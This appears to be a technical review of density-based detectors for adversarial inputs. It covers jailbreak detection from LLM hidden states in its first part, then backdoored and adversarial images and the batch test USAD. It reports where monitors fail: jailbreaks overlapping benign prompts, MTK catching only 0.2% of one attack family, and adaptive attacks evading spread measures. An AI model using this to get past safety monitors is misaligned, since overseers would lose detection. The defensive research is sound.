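A hidden state is the set of activations that a language model produces at one layer for a piece of text. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply a class-conditional kernel density to hidden states to detect adversarial prompts. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses kernel density estimation only when another method fails, and applies it to a single number per prompt that measures how far the prompt's representation has shifted.

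The most closely related methods use Gaussians. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits one Gaussian to benign prompts and another to malicious prompts, then tracks the hidden states relative to both groups while the model writes its answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance and other density scores to activations, but to detect unusual model behaviour rather than adversarial prompts.

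In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a new source. They reduced the hidden states to at most 32 dimensions and fitted one Gaussian to each known source. For each known source, they calculated the share of its prompts that were at least as far from the source's mean as the new prompt. They averaged the negative logarithm of this share over the last ten prompts and kept the lowest average among the sources. If this stayed above a threshold for three steps in a row, they concluded that no known source fit the stream. The method detected 45.8% of unseen sources. A low density here indicates a new kind of attack, so the score does not separate attacks from ordinary prompts.

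Many other studies train a classifier on labelled prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) did this in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, using 240 prompts for one model and 400 for another, and called their findings preliminary. *PIShield* (2025), which detects instructions hidden in the data a model reads, lists its reliance on labelled data as a limitation.

### When attacks and benign prompts overlap

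Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted LLaMA-3.1-8B's hidden states for seven families of jailbreaks and several sets of benign prompts. The jailbreak families were in different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including ones on sensitive subjects.

If the overlap exists in the full hidden states, it limits every detector that uses only them. Suppose two distributions, one of attacks and one of benign prompts, share 30% of their probability. Then for any rule,

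true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 70%.

At a false positive rate of 5%, no detector could catch more than 75% of attacks. A threshold on the density of benign prompts can do much worse than this limit. Suppose a family of attacks occupies a small region that also contains 1% of benign prompts, while another 40% of benign prompts lie in sparser regions. A classifier trained on examples of the family could flag the region and misclassify only that 1%. A density threshold high enough to catch the attacks would also flag the prompts in sparser regions, for a total of 41% of benign prompts, and a threshold low enough to avoid flagging those prompts would miss the attacks.

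The number of regions that attacks occupy matters only if the detector models attacks as well as benign prompts. Suppose attacks cluster around −4 and 4, with benign prompts around 0. The attack mean and the benign mean are both 0, so a detector that compares a prompt's distances to the two means gives every prompt the same score. *SALLIE* (2026) describes an earlier detector of this general kind, which compares a prompt's hidden states with the average benign and attack states at each layer.

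The plots are weak evidence of how much the groups overlap. Dang and colleagues used PCA to reduce each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to three. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that separate the groups. Two groups that overlap completely in a plot could be perfectly separate in a discarded direction. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots cannot show whether attacks share a common direction in the full space.

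A plot with a clear gap can also mislead. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) use t-SNE to show jailbreaks and benign prompts as separate clusters in two dimensions. The width of the gap in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence of how well a density threshold would work. The clusters may also reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreaks tend to lie nearer malicious prompts in early layers and move towards benign ones in deeper layers. A density measured only near the output could therefore miss them. The paper's detector, MTK, instead ranks the nearest benign and malicious reference prompts at each layer and flags unusual patterns.

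*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK and three other detectors that use a model's internal signals. When MTK's threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions, its false positive rate on prompts from real users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A density threshold would face the same problem if real prompts were more varied than the reference set.

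With the threshold reset using real prompts, MTK had an AUC of 91.8% against one family of attacks on Llama-3 but detected only 0.2% of them. This is possible because attacks can score higher than about 92% of benign prompts and still fall below the top 5% that the threshold flags. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of attacks from the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. With a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors had an average detection rate above 41.6% across twelve attack families on any model.

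The choice of reference prompts also had a large effect. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples resembling the missed family. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

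## Later tests, and why results on CIFAR-10 disagree

Since 2018, researchers other than its inventors have tested the density detector on new networks, datasets and attacks. Its scores in these tests vary as widely as the original ones.

### Backdoored inputs

An attacker who can tamper with a network's training can plant a backdoor by adding a small fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and giving them a wrong label. The trained network then works normally except on images that contain the trigger. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tested whether four detectors designed for adversarial examples also catch backdoored inputs.

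They used MNIST digits, traffic signs in 43 classes and photographs of 83 celebrities, with networks of 4, 8 and 16 layers. The trigger was a small square or, in one test on faces, a watermark spread over the whole image. They applied a threshold to class density alone, with σ set to 1.2 for digits, 0.1 for signs and 0.5 for faces. The table gives the AUCs for density and for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

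| Dataset and trigger | Density, Carlini-Wagner | Density, backdoor | LID, Carlini-Wagner | LID, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 85.49% | 99.99% | 92.53% | 96.70% |
| Traffic signs, square | 79.52% | 99.25% | 90.74% | 99.25% |
| Faces, square | 80.75% | 99.64% | 82.90% | 87.65% |
| Faces, watermark | 77.95% | 70.85% | 85.10% | 75.88% |

Density detected the square triggers almost perfectly but was weaker than LID against every Carlini-Wagner attack. Jin and colleagues explain that one trigger has to work on every image, so it moves inputs further from the boundary and from normal data than a change tailored to one image. The long-running iterative attack, which density also detected well, has a similar effect.

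The backdoor results depend on having clean stored examples. On MNIST, Jin and colleagues added the trigger to 6,000 training images and labelled them all as the digit 1. A defender who stored the whole training set would have those images among the examples of that class, so a new image with the trigger would probably get a high density. Jin and colleagues assume that the defender has enough clean images, but someone who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data may not.

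Even the MNIST result for the Carlini-Wagner attack is lower than earlier ones. Ma and colleagues measured an AUC of 95.15% for density, and Pang and colleagues measured 99.4%.

### A review with many attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors against uninformed attackers. They tested density only together with dropout uncertainty, as in Feinman and colleagues' main detector. For each attack, they trained a new logistic regression on 70% of the test data and tested it on the rest, counting noisy images as clean.

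They reported detection rates at whatever false positive rate the regression produced. The table shows averages over 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset. Tiny-ImageNet consists of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Density and dropout, attacks caught | False positives | LID, attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.97% | 2.32% | 76.10% | 1.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.32% | 3.94% | 67.06% | 9.99% |
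| SVHN | 48.74% | 8.56% | 58.54% | 10.76% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 30.58% | 1.89% | 45.88% | 8.10% |

LID was clearly better on MNIST, where it caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. On the other datasets it also raised more false alarms, so part of its lead may come from a looser threshold.

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector detected 99.89% of images from one strong iterative attack but 21.12% from a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. It detected none from the Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients. On Tiny-ImageNet, it detected no adversarial images in 7 of the 17 settings.

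The detection rate of zero here may come from the mix of training examples rather than from attacked images looking more normal than clean ones. If there was one noisy image for each clean and attacked one, two thirds of the regression's training examples were negatives. When neither measurement helps, the regression gives every input about a one-in-three chance of being adversarial and flags none of them. The false positive rate was also zero in those seven settings, which fits this explanation.

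Aldahdooh and colleagues partly blame the bandwidth for the failures on Tiny-ImageNet. They used a bandwidth of 0.26 on both Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10, although the networks were very different. Ma and colleagues had used the same value on CIFAR-10.

### The CIFAR-10 studies side by side

The table compares CIFAR-10 tests that used the Carlini-Wagner attack on ordinarily trained networks. Where the kernel is known, the bandwidth is σ in exp(−distance²/σ²). A dash marks a missing value.

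| Study | Version of the attack | Network and accuracy | σ | Negatives | Trained on attacks | Result | Share of images whose density rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Fewest pixels | 12 layers, 82.6% | — | Each image's original | No | Density fell for 92.4% | At most 7.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Euclidean, closest example | Residual, 32 layers, 91.5% | — | Each image's original | No | Density rose for 80% | 80% |
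| Ma and colleagues | Euclidean, κ = 0 | Similar to Feinman and colleagues' | 0.37 | Clean and noisy images | Yes | AUC 91.35% | At most 59% |
| Pang and colleagues | Euclidean, κ = 0 | Residual, 32 layers, 92.9% | 1.96 | Clean images | No | AUC 95.3% | At most 31% |
| Wan and colleagues | — | Residual, 32 layers | — | Clean images | No | AUC 76.5% | At most 69% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Largest pixel change, κ = 0 | 8 layers, 89.1% | 0.26 as published | Clean and noisy images | Yes, with dropout uncertainty | 21.12% caught at 4.54% false positives | — |

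The last column puts the before-and-after counts and the AUCs on one scale. If the density rises for a share p of images, the AUC is at most 1 − p²/2, as the section on the re-test explained. Turning this around gives

p ≤ √( 2 · (1 − AUC) ).

Pang and colleagues' AUC of 95.3% therefore means that the attack raised the density of at most 31% of images. For Ma and colleagues, the same calculation uses 82.7%, the lowest AUC on clean images alone that is consistent with their overall figure. Both limits assume that the clean test images are the originals, or at least similar to them, and that the detector flags images with low density.

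The 80% is therefore in real conflict with the high AUCs, and the use of different measures cannot explain it.

Two more studies agree better with Carlini and Wagner. Wang and colleagues found that a threshold on density caught an average of 29.2% of low-confidence attacks across false positive rates from 0 to 20%. If the density rises for 80% of images, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 20 points, so this average could be at most 30%. Lee and colleagues combined density with the highest class probability, which also did little better than guessing on a residual network.

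### Differences that cannot explain the conflict

The version of the attack cannot explain the disagreement, although it is the most visible difference between Feinman and colleagues' experiment and the re-test. Ma and colleagues used the Euclidean version, as Carlini and Wagner did, and density still worked well. Confidence cannot explain the disagreement either, because all these attacks aimed to get the image just past the boundary.

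The noisy images among Ma and colleagues' negatives could have raised their AUC, but the 59% limit already allows for the largest possible effect. Pang and colleagues got a higher AUC without noisy images.

Differences in the networks' accuracy can't explain in general why density works in some tests and not others. It worked in Pang and colleagues' tests, although their network was slightly more accurate than Carlini and Wagner's. Both networks had 32 layers and a residual design.

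Another possible explanation is that the network had already mislabelled some of the original images, since such images often have low densities that an attack could easily raise. Carlini and Wagner's network mislabelled 8.5% of clean test images. Even if their count included all of these and the attack raised the density of every one, it must still have raised the density of at least 78% of the others.

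Carlini and Wagner's printed formula is missing a minus sign, but unless they used different code for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error was only in print. If their code had the same error, a higher score would mean that an image was further from the training data, and the 80% would support Feinman and colleagues. But the same code would then have failed on MNIST, where the detector worked.

### Whether training could have reversed the test

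Some detectors may have learned to treat high density as a sign of an attack, since logistic regression on a single measurement can learn to flag either high or low values. If an attack raises nearly every image's density far enough, a threshold that flags low densities might have an AUC of 9%, while a regression trained on examples of that attack would flag high densities instead and reach 91%. Ma and colleagues' 91.35% would then be consistent with Carlini and Wagner's count.

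Such reversals do happen with other measurements, as Ma and colleagues' tests of dropout uncertainty showed.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tests detectors designed to recognise images from outside the training data. On ImageNet, NNGuide, a nearest-neighbour detector, had an AUC of 73.53% against the fast gradient sign method and 0.12% against projected gradient descent, an attack that resembles the basic iterative method but starts from a random point near the original image. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC against projected gradient descent to 99.88% but lower the AUC against the fast gradient sign method to 26.47%.

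Ma and colleagues' tests of a density detector trained only on the fast gradient method can show whether this happened with density. If the Carlini-Wagner attack had raised densities while the fast gradient method lowered them, the AUC for the Carlini-Wagner attack would have dropped from 91% to about 9%. Instead, it changed by less than a percentage point. The AUC for the long-running attack fell further but stayed far too high for a reversal.

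The regression therefore used the same warning sign, either low or high density, for every attack. The transfer results alone do not show which, but Feinman and colleagues, with a similar network, found that the long-running attack lowered the density of nearly every image. If the same happened in Ma and colleagues' network, low density was the warning sign for all five attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack. The direction is known for Pang and colleagues' result because they flagged images whose density fell below a fixed threshold.

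In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested trained detectors more broadly. They also made adversarial images on a substitute network and sent them to the original classifier. They list the same false positive rates for both tests, so they evidently did not retrain the detectors. The table shows their results for projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10.

| Limit on the change | Made on the classifier, caught | Made on the substitute, caught | False positives |
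|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 0.25 | 36.99% | 59.13% | 6.79% |
| Euclidean, 0.3125 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 0.11% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 55.01% | 11.32% | 9.26% |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 92.27% | 1.87% | 0.96% |
| Per pixel, 16/255 | 99.89% | 0.26% | 0.00% |

This pattern looks like a reversal in the measurements as the changes to the images grow. With the smallest change, the classifier may be less certain about attacked images than clean ones, or the attacked images may lie in sparser regions, and the regression learns to flag that. With the largest changes, the same measurements may deviate in the opposite direction. At some size in between, attacked and clean images would overlap, and the regression could not separate them. Images made on a substitute usually affect the original classifier less, so a detector trained on extreme images would miss them.

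But the table does not show that density reversed, because dropout uncertainty could have caused the whole pattern, as it did for Ma and colleagues. A simpler explanation for the poor results in the last two rows is that a regression trained on extreme images may set its threshold too far out to catch milder ones, even if they deviate in the same direction. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the misses to transferred images having high density and low uncertainty, but they don't report separate scores for density and uncertainty.

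### Bandwidth and the arrangement of the features

Changing the bandwidth alone can reverse the before-and-after comparison. Suppose the source class has training features at 0 and 4, and the target class at 7 and 7.5. An attack moves an input from 0.1 to 6, just past the midpoint between the classes.

| σ | Density of the original | Density after the attack | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
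| 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.009 | Density falls |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.904 | Density rises |

With the narrow kernel, the original has a high density because it lies next to a training example. With the wide kernel, density depends more on the spread of the whole class, and the target class is more compact. Without Carlini and Wagner's σ, nobody can tell whether this happened in their test. It can't be inferred from the other studies' bandwidths, because typical distances between feature vectors differ between networks.

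Training can also change those distances and how tightly each class clusters, even in networks of the same design. Wan and colleagues used 32-layer residual networks, as Pang and colleagues did, but their AUCs after ordinary training were much lower. Something other than the number of layers must have caused the difference, such as the training settings, the strength of the attacks or the bandwidth.

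The results therefore most likely conflict because the experiments differed in bandwidth, in the arrangement of the features, or in both. This is an inference by elimination. A direct test, which none of the compared studies ran, would vary σ on one trained network and one set of attacked images, and report both the before-and-after count and the AUC.

### Detection in 2026: testing a batch of inputs

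Recent papers on detecting adversarial images tend to use baselines other than kernel density. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) compares its method with LID, the Mahalanobis detector and a detector based on inconsistent sensitivity. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* uses only LID and the Mahalanobis detector as baselines. The main figures for kernel density on full ImageNet photographs are still those that Wan and colleagues published in 2020.

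Kernels remain in use for a different question. The density detector asks whether one input lies in a sparse region. A two-sample test asks whether a whole batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a reference set X, a batch Y and a kernel k,

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 · (average k between X and Y).

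The last average is closely related to class density, but the examples are not sorted by class. It is the density of the batch around the reference set, averaged over the batch. The other two averages measure how tightly each set clusters.

A batch can look unusual even if every input in it looks normal. For example, the reference set could be the one-dimensional class with features at 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and three attacked inputs could have features at 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. With σ = 0.5, their densities are 0.575, 0.579 and 0.575, about the same as for a typical clean input, so a density threshold misses all three. But the attacked inputs are much closer together than the clean examples. The average kernel value between different inputs is 0.92 in the batch and 0.25 in the reference set.

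MMD² is only 0.024 in this example because it responds mainly to a shift in the data's location. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed the method USAD (June 2026) around spread. For a Gaussian kernel, they define the spread of a set as one minus the average kernel value between different members. The spread is 0.75 for the reference set and 0.08 for the batch, so the squared difference is 0.45.

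USAD combines this with a measure of local stability. It adds slight random noise to each image 200 times, computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, and compares these matrices with those of clean images. To set the threshold, it pools the reference set and the batch, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per batch, as long as the reference set represents normal traffic.

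Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. USAD detected essentially every batch of ten images attacked by projected gradient descent with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, while the best MMD method detected 75.2%. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network and batches of 50, USAD detected at least 96.6% of batches for each of five attacks at the same limit. At 1/255, the detection rate fell to between 13.5% and 74.8%.

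Varying the bandwidth from a quarter to four times its usual value changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point in the one setting where this was tested.

In most of these tests, every image in the batch was an attack. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm on CIFAR-10 when attacks made up less of the batch, with a limit of 8/255 and 100 reference images.

| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
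|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

When attacks make up 2% of a batch, the alarm rate is not far above the 5% expected for clean batches. Zhou and colleagues calculate that detecting half the share of attacks requires about four times as much data. Enlarging only the batch helps less and less, because the size of the reference set also limits the test.

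Harmless changes in the data can also cause alarms. Zhou and colleagues tested the two measures separately on clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The stability measure flagged 7.8% of batches and the spread measure 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%.

They also tested informed attackers. When the attack tried both to change the labels and to keep the combined statistic low, USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20. The measure of spread alone was much easier to evade, and its detection rate on batches of 10 fell from 100% to 18.6%.

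USAD was weaker against an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, detecting 44.8% of batches of 50 images. PFD, a recent detector that scores images one at a time, detected none of the images when the same kind of attack targeted it. The first rate is a share of batches and the second is a share of images, so they aren't directly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues cite Feinman and colleagues' work as a reason to expect abnormal features but do not include class density among their baselines. They describe USAD as a monitor to use alongside detectors for single inputs. After an alarm, an operator could rank the images in the batch by their contribution to the statistic, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the whole batch.
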